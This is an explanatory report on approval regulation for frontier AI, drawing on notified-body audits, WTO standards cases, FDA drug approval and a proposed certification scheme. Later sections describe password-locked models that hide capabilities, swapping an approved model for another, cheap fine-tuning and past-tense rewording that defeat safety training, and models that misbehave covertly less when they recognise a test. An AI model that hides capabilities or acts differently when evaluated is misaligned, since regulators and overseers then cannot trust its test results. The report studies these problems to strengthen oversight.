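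In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and tightened the rules for designating notified bodies. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect in 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required auditors to test product samples. Experts from the Commission and other countries also had to help assess each notified body, so that a lenient national authority could not designate one alone. Too few notified bodies qualified under the stricter rules in time to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028.

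An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines an AI developer's documents and practices much as TÜV examined PIP's. A dishonest developer could show auditors one model and release another, or leave alarming test results out of its records. Surprise visits and independent tests of the released model would make this harder, but auditors would need a right of access that the developer cannot refuse, and a voluntary scheme does not give them one.

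### Trade agreements

Standards can also bind governments. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that sets mandatory rules for a product has to use relevant international standards as a basis for them, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. A government that follows such a standard also gains a rebuttable presumption that its rule does not obstruct trade unnecessarily. The EU offers companies a similar advantage.

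A companion WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health does much the same for food. It names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the early 1960s, as the source of international food standards. Codex standards are voluntary in themselves, but under the agreement a government that wants stricter protection must be able to justify it scientifically.

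The dispute over beef hormones shows what happens to a government that loses at the WTO. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and from 1989 it applied the ban to American beef. In 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, to adopt standards that treated five of the hormones as safe when used properly. The United States and Canada then took the Community to the WTO. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Community was free to aim for more protection than the Codex standards provided, but had not supported its ban with an adequate risk assessment.

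An arbitrator gave the Community until May 1999 to comply, but it kept the ban. The WTO can allow the winning side to retaliate up to the value of the trade it has lost, but it cannot fine a member or strike down its laws. In July 1999 arbitrators set that value at 116.8 million US dollars a year for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year for Canada. The United States then put duties of 100% on selected European foods, including Roquefort cheese. The ban is still in force, but under a 2009 settlement Europe opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle and the United States agreed to lift its duties in stages.

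Other governments have changed their rules after losing. Peru challenged a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although a Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifier. The Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, and Europe amended the regulation the following year. The Appellate Body also held that an international standard could count under the agreement even if the standards body had not adopted it by consensus. A country that loses a vote in an ISO committee might therefore still have to take the resulting standard into account when it regulates.

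These rulings would be harder to obtain today. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. The EU, China, Japan and other WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not. A trade dispute over AI rules between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could therefore end without a binding decision.

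The trade rules have two further weaknesses as a basis for AI regulation. The agreement on technical barriers applies to goods, so it would cover a car or a medical device that contains AI. A company that sells access to a model over the internet probably supplies a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has much weaker provisions on international standards. The duty to use standards also applies only to governments that choose to regulate, so a country with no AI rules breaks no obligation, though one with strict rules may have to defend them.

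### Stopping a particular model

Suppose a developer's tests show, a week before release, that a new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. If the developer ignored its own procedure and released the model, a certifier might eventually suspend its certificate, but the release would still be lawful. A WTO complaint would be against a government and would take years. European authorities could order a non-compliant high-risk system off their market, but that power comes from the AI Act. The harmonised standard only helps them and the company establish whether the system complies.

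These routes work best when a company needs customers' trust or access to a large market, and when an auditor can check compliance from records. They can make such a company document its risks, keep logs, report incidents and correct failures in its procedures. They have much less effect on a model that a developer uses only internally or gives away for download, because no buyer asks for a certificate. To prevent a release, a regulator needs a legal ban like the FDA's on unapproved drugs.

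## How FDA approval works

US law bans the sale of unapproved drugs, and most of the FDA's work on new drugs is deciding when to lift that ban. A company must go through the agency twice, before testing a drug on people and again before selling it. The company runs and pays for the trials in between, which usually take far longer than the FDA's review.

### From the laboratory to the market

The company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the results to the FDA in an investigational new drug application, together with its plans for human trials and for manufacturing the drug. Human trials can start 30 days later unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, according to *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes*, so the company does not need the agency's explicit approval at this stage.

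Trials normally run in three phases. In phase I, the company gives the drug to a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase II, it gives the drug to patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work. Phase III trials are larger, often compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and supply most of the evidence for the final decision. The FDA can also put a trial on hold after it has started.

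If the results are good enough, the company submits a new drug application, or a biologics licence application for products such as vaccines and antibodies. The application covers the drug's chemistry, manufacture and pharmacology as well as the trial results. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a set of commitments that the agency negotiated with the companies whose fees help pay for reviews, describes the steps that follow. The FDA encourages a company to meet its reviewers at least two months before submitting, to agree on what a complete application will contain. Once the application arrives, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review, and can refuse to file it. By day 74 the agency tells the company about any problems it has found. The two sides talk again around the middle of the review and towards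 the end, and the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice.

The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new active ingredients and biological products within 10 months of the filing date, which is 60 days after submission. The target is 6 months for priority applications, which are for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. A company therefore waits about 12 months after submission for a standard decision, or 8 months for a priority one. If the company submits major new data during the review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months, but only once per review cycle.

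The FDA finally either approves the drug or sends a "complete response" that lists what is wrong. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, and the FDA then aims to decide within two or six months, depending on how much it has to review. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives preliminary first-cycle approval rates of 76% for priority applications filed in fiscal year 2024 and 68% for standard ones. These rates are high partly because companies abandon most unsuccessful drugs during the trials. The agency also met most of its deadlines that year, deciding on time 38 of 40 priority applications for new active ingredients and biological products and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due.

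### How long it takes

*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali et al., 2023) examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. The median time from the application for human testing to approval was 8.3 years, or 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of three expedited programmes. These programmes give companies more contact with reviewers or let the FDA approve a drug on earlier evidence, such as tumours shrinking rather than patients living longer. The programmes may not account for the whole difference, because they cover drugs for serious conditions, and companies might develop those drugs faster anyway.

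*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer total for 2011–2020, about 10.5 years from phase I to approval. Phase I took 2.3 years, phase II 3.6, phase III 3.3 and the regulatory process 1.3. On either estimate, testing takes most of the time. Cutting a standard FDA review from twelve months to two would shorten an 8.3-year process by only about a tenth.

The FDA has tried to cut review times by that much. In June 2025 it announced a voucher programme with reviews of one to two months for drugs that matched national priorities, such as affordability and domestic manufacturing. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) counts 22 drugs with vouchers and 12 approvals, several of them at least eight months earlier than usual. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult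 to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The programme also drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department disputes this.

A regulator that can speed up approval of one company's product can do that company a valuable favour, and so can the politicians who appoint the regulator's leaders. Member states would likewise tempt an international AI regulator to grant such favours.

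The FDA is also short of staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements in 2025. Its nominee for commissioner was still waiting for confirmation then. The latest published review figures stop at September 2025, so they show little about how the vacancies have affected the FDA's ability to finish reviews on time.

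The FDA uses this process for only some of the products it regulates. For medical devices, the requirements depend on risk. Most low-risk devices, such as elastic bandages, need no review before sale. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices take this route. Under a 1976 law, the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval based on laboratory, animal and clinical evidence. By contrast, as *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) notes, the FDA relies on inspections for most food and has no veto. "FDA-style regulation" could therefore mean anything from occasional inspections to a decade of trials.

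### How the FDA won its veto

In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S. E. Massengill company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, describes what followed. The company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was toxic, and shipped it around the country, mainly for children. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association found that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died.

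Massengill had not been legally required to test the product for safety. The FDA could legally seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded with the 1938 act, which made companies give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Companies did not have to show that their drugs worked.

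Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that deadline. Companies sold the sedative in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1960, an American company applied to sell it, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate. Each time the company resubmitted, the 60 days began again. The application was still pending when doctors abroad identified the danger in late 1961. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17. The company had already given samples to American doctors for what it called research, which the law then barely controlled.

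The 1962 amendments required companies to prove in clinical trials that a drug was effective as well as safe, and tripled the FDA's review period to 180 days. Companies now needed explicit approval to sell a drug, whereas before they could start selling if the FDA missed its deadline. The amendments also tightened federal control over trials on people.

Congress had been considering drug legislation before both disasters, but it acted only after them. The difference between the 1938 and 1962 rules would matter a great deal in an international body, whose member states might fail to agree. If they deadlocked, a company could release its model under the 1938 rule but not under the 1962 rule. Any group of states able to prevent a decision could therefore use the 1962 rule to block releases by a rival's companies.

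### Enforcement

The FDA's tools differ in how much help it needs to use them.

| Tool | Effect | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Stops a trial from starting or continuing | The FDA alone |
| Refusal to approve | Keeps a drug off the market | The FDA alone, though the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court |
| Withdrawal of approval | Ends legal sales | The FDA, normally after offering a hearing |
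| Recall | Removes products already on sale | Usually the company, at the FDA's request |
| Import refusal | Keeps foreign goods out | The FDA decides and customs carries it out |
| Seizure | Takes particular goods off the market | A federal court, at the Justice Department's request |
| Injunction | Orders a company to stop or change what it is doing | A federal court, at the Justice Department's request |
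| Prosecution | Punishes companies and individuals | The Justice Department and a criminal court |

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, biological products and controlled drugs such as opioids, but it has to ask companies to recall most other drugs. They usually agree, because they would otherwise face bad publicity and seizure of the drug.

The FDA can refuse approval by itself, but it needs courts, customs officers or the company's cooperation to remove a product already on the market. An international regulator could also refuse approval by itself, if its treaty allowed it, but it would need its member states to enforce the refusal because it would have no courts, police or customs service.

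Border controls also give the FDA some power over factories it has not visited. Its import alerts list firms and products whose shipments staff can detain without examining each one. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the agency added 75 manufacturing sites to these lists for quality reasons in fiscal year 2024. More than 60% of the additions involved the FDA's power to demand records from a manufacturer, and 40% of import alerts concerned sites it had never inspected. The threat of detention works because a factory that ignores the FDA loses access to American buyers.

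### How much evidence is enough

A regulator has to decide before it knows for certain whether a product is safe. Let p be the probability that it is safe, B the benefit of approving it if it is safe, and H the harm of approving it if it is not. Refusal brings neither. The expected value of approval is then the chance of benefit minus the chance of harm:

pB − (1 − p)H

This is zero or more when p is at least H/(B + H), so a regulator that wants to do more good than harm should approve at or above that threshold.

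For a product with B = 10 and H = 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. If the evidence so far puts the probability of safety at 0.80, the regulator should refuse, because approval has an expected value of 8 − 18 = −10.

Suppose the regulator requires a test that 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe products pass. Out of 100 products like this one, 80 are safe and 20 are not. The test passes 76 of the safe products and 4 of the unsafe ones, so 76 of the 80 that pass are safe. A pass therefore raises the probability of safety from 0.80 to 0.95, which is above the threshold. The expected value of approval is now 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so the regulator should approve. If the product fails, the probability of safety drops to 0.20 and the regulator should refuse.

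The result depends on how well the test catches unsafe products. If half of the unsafe ones passed instead of a fifth, 76 of the 86 passing products would be safe (about 0.88), and the regulator should refuse even a product that passed.

The FDA weighs benefits and risks case by case rather than calculating its decisions this way, and real products are not simply safe or unsafe. But the rule helps explain why the FDA will approve a highly toxic cancer drug and reject a headache pill with much milder side effects. For patients who would otherwise die, B is very large, so the threshold is lower. The rule also accounts for the downside of caution, since a regulator that refuses a safe product loses B. If the public blames a regulator for harmful products but seldom for delaying useful ones, the regulator may set its threshold too high.

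### Why testing and the veto work together

Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more under approval regulation because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence before a launch than the company itself would. In the same example, suppose the company gains 10 if its product is safe but loses only 10 if it is unsafe, because other people bear most of the harm. The company's own threshold for selling is then a 10/20, or 0.50, probability that the product is safe. If that probability is 0.80, the company would sell the product untested and expect to gain 6.

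Running the test first would let the company drop a product that failed, raising its expected gain to 7.2. If the test cost 2, the company would not run it voluntarily. If the regulator can veto the product, however, the company earns nothing unless the product passes, so it is worth paying 2 for an expected gain of 7.2. The expected result for society improves from −10 to 4, before subtracting the cost of the test. The regulator achieves this through its power to refuse approval, without running or paying for the test.

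According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main burden of this kind of regulation comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. This fits the figures on development times, since the review takes up a small part of the total.

The veto also gives companies a reason to behave well, because they will need the agency's approval for later drugs. Carpenter points out that drug companies make more of their profit from new products than from old ones, since patents expire. A good reputation with the agency can make the next approval faster and more likely. The incentive should be weaker for a start-up with a single drug, or for a company in financial trouble that may not survive to file another application.

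All this requires the regulator to know what companies are doing. In Carpenter and Ezell's account, several features of the drug industry make that easier:

- A molecule is a definite thing, so everyone knows which product the FDA has approved.
- Companies have to register a drug with the FDA before they test it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials.
- Researchers have studied common dangers such as liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely they are.
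- Insurers generally pay only for recognised products, which makes a large secret market in new drugs hard to sustain.

Even with these advantages, the FDA may lack phase III records that companies hold, and researchers never report many important trials. Carpenter and Ezell explain why the two powers reinforce each other, but they don't settle whether the extra testing is worth the delay, and they take no position on whether approval regulation is the best way to regulate drugs.

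### After approval

Trials before approval can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of 3,000 trial participants will have it. The FDA therefore continues to inspect factories, collect reports of side effects and revise warnings after a drug goes on sale. Companies also need the FDA's approval for major changes to an approved product. In fiscal year 2024 they filed 1,411 manufacturing changes that required prior approval, compared with 73 applications for new active ingredients and biological products. The FDA aims to decide on these manufacturing changes within four months.

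The FDA can also make a company carry out further studies, but its record here is much weaker. A 2014 study by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg, which Carpenter and Ezell cite, followed the drugs the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do post-approval studies and had submitted results for another 8.

More recent figures are not much better. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 1,636 required studies were still open on 30 September 2024, and 489 of them (30%) were behind schedule or had ended early without a final report. Companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 requirements that the agency imposed in fiscal year 2018, at least six years earlier. Another 24% were running late, and the FDA had released companies from 20% because the study was no longer feasible or useful or the company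 had withdrawn the drug.

Companies did better on studies they had agreed to without a legal obligation, fulfilling 69 of the 100 such commitments from the same year. The two groups contain different kinds of study, so this does not show that voluntary promises work better than legal duties. The required studies include trials in children and investigations of serious safety risks, which can be hard to carry out.

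Most postmarketing studies are eventually closed. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks the 1,636 studies that were open in September 2007. By late 2024 the agency had closed 98% of them. But in its main drug centre, 406 of the 1,553 studies closed because the FDA released the company from an obligation it had not met.

Other evidence is more favourable. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found that companies had completed post-approval studies for nearly nine in ten drugs with such obligations, as reported in *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026). This figure is hard to compare directly with the FDA's because it counts drugs, whereas the FDA counts individual studies, and one drug can have several.

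One likely reason for the delays is that the company already has its approval. The FDA can withdraw it, but by then patients may depend on the drug, so a threat to withdraw approval is less believable than a threat to refuse it would have been. The agency can also fine companies that fail to carry out required studies in adults, but the law forbids such fines for studies in children. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) examined 137 required studies in children for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019. Companies fell behind on 65. The FDA sent formal noncompliance letters about 9, and 7 of those were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

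The difference was similar in September 2024, when about 41% of the open studies in children were off schedule, compared with 25% of the required safety studies. Difficulty in recruiting children probably explains part of the gap. The rate was only 17% for studies that must confirm the benefit of a drug approved on early evidence. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require a company to start such a study before approval, while the agency can still refuse it.

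## What an AI approval agency would approve, and on what tests

Frontier AI may lack the features of the drug industry that make the FDA's job easier. Carpenter and Ezell treat these features as conditions for approval regulation: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure the risks, testing and development that the regulator can observe, and control of unapproved activity. In 2024 they found that frontier AI met these conditions poorly, though they thought new policies or changes in the industry could help. They judged the greatest impediments to be the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and, perhaps most important, the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

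### What counts as the product

A drug's active molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients, and a report of liver damage at one hospital is evidence about the drug everywhere.

A frontier model is much less fixed. Its developer can change what it can do or what it refuses to do by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Without changing the model's parameters, a deployer can build software around it that searches the web, runs code, or tries a task many times and keeps the best result. Any of these changes can make the model more dangerous.

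A regulator would have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as a new product. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the agency with applications, but requiring it for none would let a company win approval for a weaker version of a model and then sell a stronger one. Carpenter and Ezell also consider a newly trained model so similar to an approved one that it might not need a separate review. Uncertainty about which versions count as the same product also weakens monitoring after release, because the regulator can't be sure that an incident with one version is relevant to the others.

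The European Commission has since drawn such a line for the EU AI Act. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This rule is easy to apply, but it misses small changes with large effects. *Certified Safe* cites an experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on fine-tuning that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

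A model's abilities can also vary while its parameters stay the same. Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which do better on hard problems when they generate more text before answering. Their abilities therefore depend partly on how much computing power the user pays for. An agency would have to test such a model at the highest setting users could reach, or approve it only up to a stated limit.

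*Certified Safe* suggests, as a general rule, that testers should use whatever methods eventual users will have. If people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, testers can work with prompts and tools. If the developer plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too. In effect, the regulator would be approving an open-weight model together with everything people could make from it.

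The rule is reasonable but hard on open-weight developers, since the regulator would give little weight to safeguards that anyone can easily remove. Approval would also be nearly irreversible, because downloaded copies would stay in use even if a tool invented a year later made them far more dangerous. A cautious regulator would therefore want stronger evidence to approve an open release than to approve the same model on a company's own servers.

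### Risks before any sale

A frontier model can cause harm as soon as it exists, whereas most drugs that fail in trials never reach patients and are unlikely to be taken and used for something else. A thief who copies the model's parameters, which amount to a single computer file, has the same model that the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars training. The developer can also use the model internally without selling it.

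Internal use of AI models weakens the regulator's position, and medicine has no close parallel. The FDA's veto works because a drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell. But an AI developer may benefit greatly from an unreleased model that writes its code and helps design the next model. If the regulator controlled only sales, the company could refuse the tests and still get part of the benefit.

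Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval earlier, for a large training run, some later modifications, or operating the data centre. When the FDA reviews plans for human trials, the drug already exists and the company has tested it on animals. A regulator authorising a training run would have no model to examine and would have to rely on forecasts of what the model could do.

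### Base models or applications

Organisations that have studied the FDA as a model for AI disagree about which products should need approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's methods carry over best to applications, because a reviewer can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. The institute sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying them to base models, the general-purpose models underneath the applications, because the regulator would have to identify all the possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for base models. It also wants developers to document these models and their training data, so that people who evaluate applications can use that information.

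The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, finds that foundation models (also called base models) are at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel. It also distinguishes where a risk originates from where it spreads out of control. For example, a model's racial bias can originate in the training data, in the developer's choices or in what users ask, but once the developer releases the model, every application built on it may inherit the bias.

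The Ada Lovelace Institute wants foundation models to need approval from regulators before release, and high-risk applications to need approval from existing agencies. It also wants oversight at the other layers of the supply chain. Developers would notify regulators of large training runs, and websites that host models for download would have to restrict or remove harmful ones.

The two institutes are partly thinking of different harms. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on who applies for the jobs and how managers use the scores, so a review of the base model would miss much of the problem. Help with making a pathogen is about equally dangerous whichever product it comes through, and if the user asks the base model directly, there is no separate application to review. Approval of base models therefore makes more sense for a short list of dangerous capabilities, and approval of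 applications for harms that depend on the setting. The AI Now Institute's objection is much stronger against a regulator that tries to foresee every harm than against one that tests for a few dangerous capabilities.

The AI Now Institute also points out that the FDA requires drugs to work, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm. The decision rule in the previous section likewise requires an estimate of a product's benefit. An agency could estimate a hiring tool's benefit by comparing its choices with those of experienced recruiters. Estimating the benefit of a model that people use for thousands of purposes would be much harder, and without that estimate the agency could not determine how much risk was worth accepting.

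Neither institute offers a finished design. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests starting with light approval requirements and strict disclosure, so that regulators can learn what to ask for. US drug regulation developed similarly. For three decades, the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market but could not block them in advance. Carpenter and Ezell see the value of learning this way but warn that it might fail for the most severe risks, because the first disaster may be hard to recover from.

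### Which companies to regulate

In 2024 everyone knew who trained the leading models, and because costs were rising, probably only a few rich companies would be able to keep up. Carpenter and Ezell thought this concentration would help a regulator, which could watch a handful of developers more closely than hundreds. But regulators knew far less about AI developers than about banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and tracked hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. Regulation had also led banks and drug companies to set up compliance departments, which keep records and deal with regulators.

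An agency that knew all the leading AI companies could still miss others with dangerous models, because a new level of capability can be very expensive to reach first but cheap to match later. *Certified Safe* treated the number of companies as a minor problem because it projected that the cost of training a single frontier model would reach a billion dollars by 2027. In December 2024, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V3 and put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 that performed about as well on several benchmarks as o1, which OpenAI had launched the previous autumn.

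Deployers are even harder to track. They can make a model riskier, for example by leaving out a safety filter, but often lack the expertise and inside information to test it properly. It is also unclear which of them belong to the AI industry. The AI Now Institute observes that if the rules covered every company that develops an AI system for its own use, Walmart would be an AI company.

After a prescription drug is approved, doctors decide who gets it, and insurers can refuse to pay for it if they think it does not help. AI has few similar controls. The AI Now Institute adds that the organisation that buys an AI system is often more powerful than the people it uses the system on, such as job applicants or criminal suspects, who may not know it is being used.

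### Hidden tests and unapproved models

An AI developer can test a model on its own computers with nobody else present, whereas a drug trial involves hospitals and patients. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could end up making decisions without the information it needs. It might know about the laboratory and the model but see only some of the tests, or know about the original model but not a modified version. It might not know that the laboratory exists. Even a regulator that saw every result could be misled if the tests missed the danger, a problem that no disclosure rule would fix.

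A company could also cheat. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which installed software in 11 million vehicles that cut their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could submit one model for approval and deploy another. It could also "password-lock" a model, training it to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password. The regulator could repeat some of the company's experiments without announcing which, and researchers are working on ways to verify what data and computing power went into a model. Whistleblowers would help as well. A Volkswagen employee, defying instructions, was the first to explain the software to regulators.

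Carpenter and Ezell thought computing power might make secret development visible, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity. When they wrote, a US executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps), but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, evaluate those models and report serious incidents, but developers do not need the Commission's permission to release them.

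DeepSeek's published figures imply that training its V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American compute threshold and a third of the European one. An agency that relied on either threshold would have had no reason to examine the model before its release.

Even perfect control of domestic AI models would not cover models from abroad, so Carpenter and Ezell expect shared rules between countries to matter far more for AI than for medicines.

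### The *Certified Safe* scheme

*Certified Safe* sets out how a single agency, a Federal AI Administration within the US Department of Energy, could approve frontier models from the first plans to the end of their use. The scheme draws mainly on type certification, the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs, rather than on the popular FDA analogy.

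| Phase | What the company does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computing power it plans to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | Applies for a training authorisation | Whether training can start, and with what safeguards |
| Training | Trains the model and plans the experiments | What the model must satisfy, and whether to pause training |
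| Showing compliance | Runs the experiments and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether to allow deployment, and on what conditions |
| After deployment | Repeats tests, reports incidents and announces changes | Whether to keep, suspend or revoke the certificate |

The scheme applies to models that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training starts, the company must describe the model's design and data, where it will be used, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the company's data centres. It must also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. A board of outside experts and agency officials checks these claims before it issues the training authorisation.

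The predictions then serve as a warning system. Suppose a company expects its model to score between 60% and 70% on a biology test halfway through training, but the model scores 85%. The company would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security, and the board could pause training. Companies would have reason to forecast honestly, since forecasting too high would commit them to unnecessary safeguards and forecasting too low could lead the board to pause training.

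While training continues, the agency draws up a certification basis, a list of the requirements the model must meet before deployment. In aviation, these lists are exact. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the take-off surface, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. A list for an AI model might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a bias test and add a special condition if the model can browse the internet by itself.

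The company proposes experiments for each requirement and runs them once the model is ready. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add private tests of its own. Some requirements will be too broad for one experiment to settle, so the company breaks its safety claim for each of these into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. If the model falls short, the company can supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to use it in fewer settings.

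A company whose model is approved receives a deployment card, which states where and how it may use the model. Any other deployment is illegal, including unauthorised use inside the company. The company also receives instructions for keeping the model safe, which require it to test the model again as new tools appear, tell the agency about planned fine-tuning, report accidents and near misses, and accept inspections.

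*Certified Safe* lists 13 challenges to its own scheme and grades five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without significant further work on them:

- A company might secretly use an unapproved model internally, or swap it for the approved one.
- It is hard to write a list of requirements that covers every serious danger.
- It is also hard to design experiments that show whether a model meets them.
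- A fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date.
- The process might slow American companies enough to cost the country its lead in AI.

*Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after six halvings, a developer in 2028 could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The agency would have to lower its computing threshold to catch every model that dangerous, but a low threshold would also cover more and more small companies as computing got cheaper. *Certified Safe* considers several tiers of scrutiny as a possible solution but does not claim to have solved the problem.

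The scheme handles models before sale better than a copy of the FDA's rules would, because it starts before training and covers internal use. Its use of aviation as an example needs some qualification, however. *Certified Safe* cites a total of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the aircraft after Boeing concealed information about one of the plane's systems.

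Engineers know from physics and long experience why an aircraft that climbs too slowly is dangerous, so they can justify the minimum climb rate in the rule. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting an AI model's test score to the harm the model will do.

### How well the tests predict behaviour

AI testers mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that it may not be possible to assign probabilities to some harms from AI.

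*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions that a safety test must meet before its results count as evidence about real use. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent what users will do, and good results must reflect a general property of the model rather than skill at passing that test.

Showing that dangerous answers are rare can require a very large sample. If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million answers without a failure. Computers can run that many tests, though no drug trial could enroll that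 many patients. The results would still prove little if the tests were unrealistic.

Making tests realistic has proved difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and performance in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. It also reports that researchers could get around safety training with changes as simple as putting a harmful request into the past tense, so a model can pass a test with one wording of a request and fail with another.

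Developers often test models on deliberately difficult or hostile prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives this as one reason why test results may not match behaviour in deployment, and why developers can miss new kinds of misbehaviour until after release. The paper proposes running a new model on a representative sample of conversations from existing services, and reports that this can help developers predict its behaviour. The method is promising for common problems, but a sample of ordinary conversations will contain few, if any, attempts to build a weapon.

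Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, changed how much a model reasoned about its situation. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing models that mention testing with models that do not.

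Making tests more realistic may not stop models from recognizing them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models. A model that knows enough about its own situation could therefore suspect a test from the task alone. An approval agency would most need reliable results on these same tasks.

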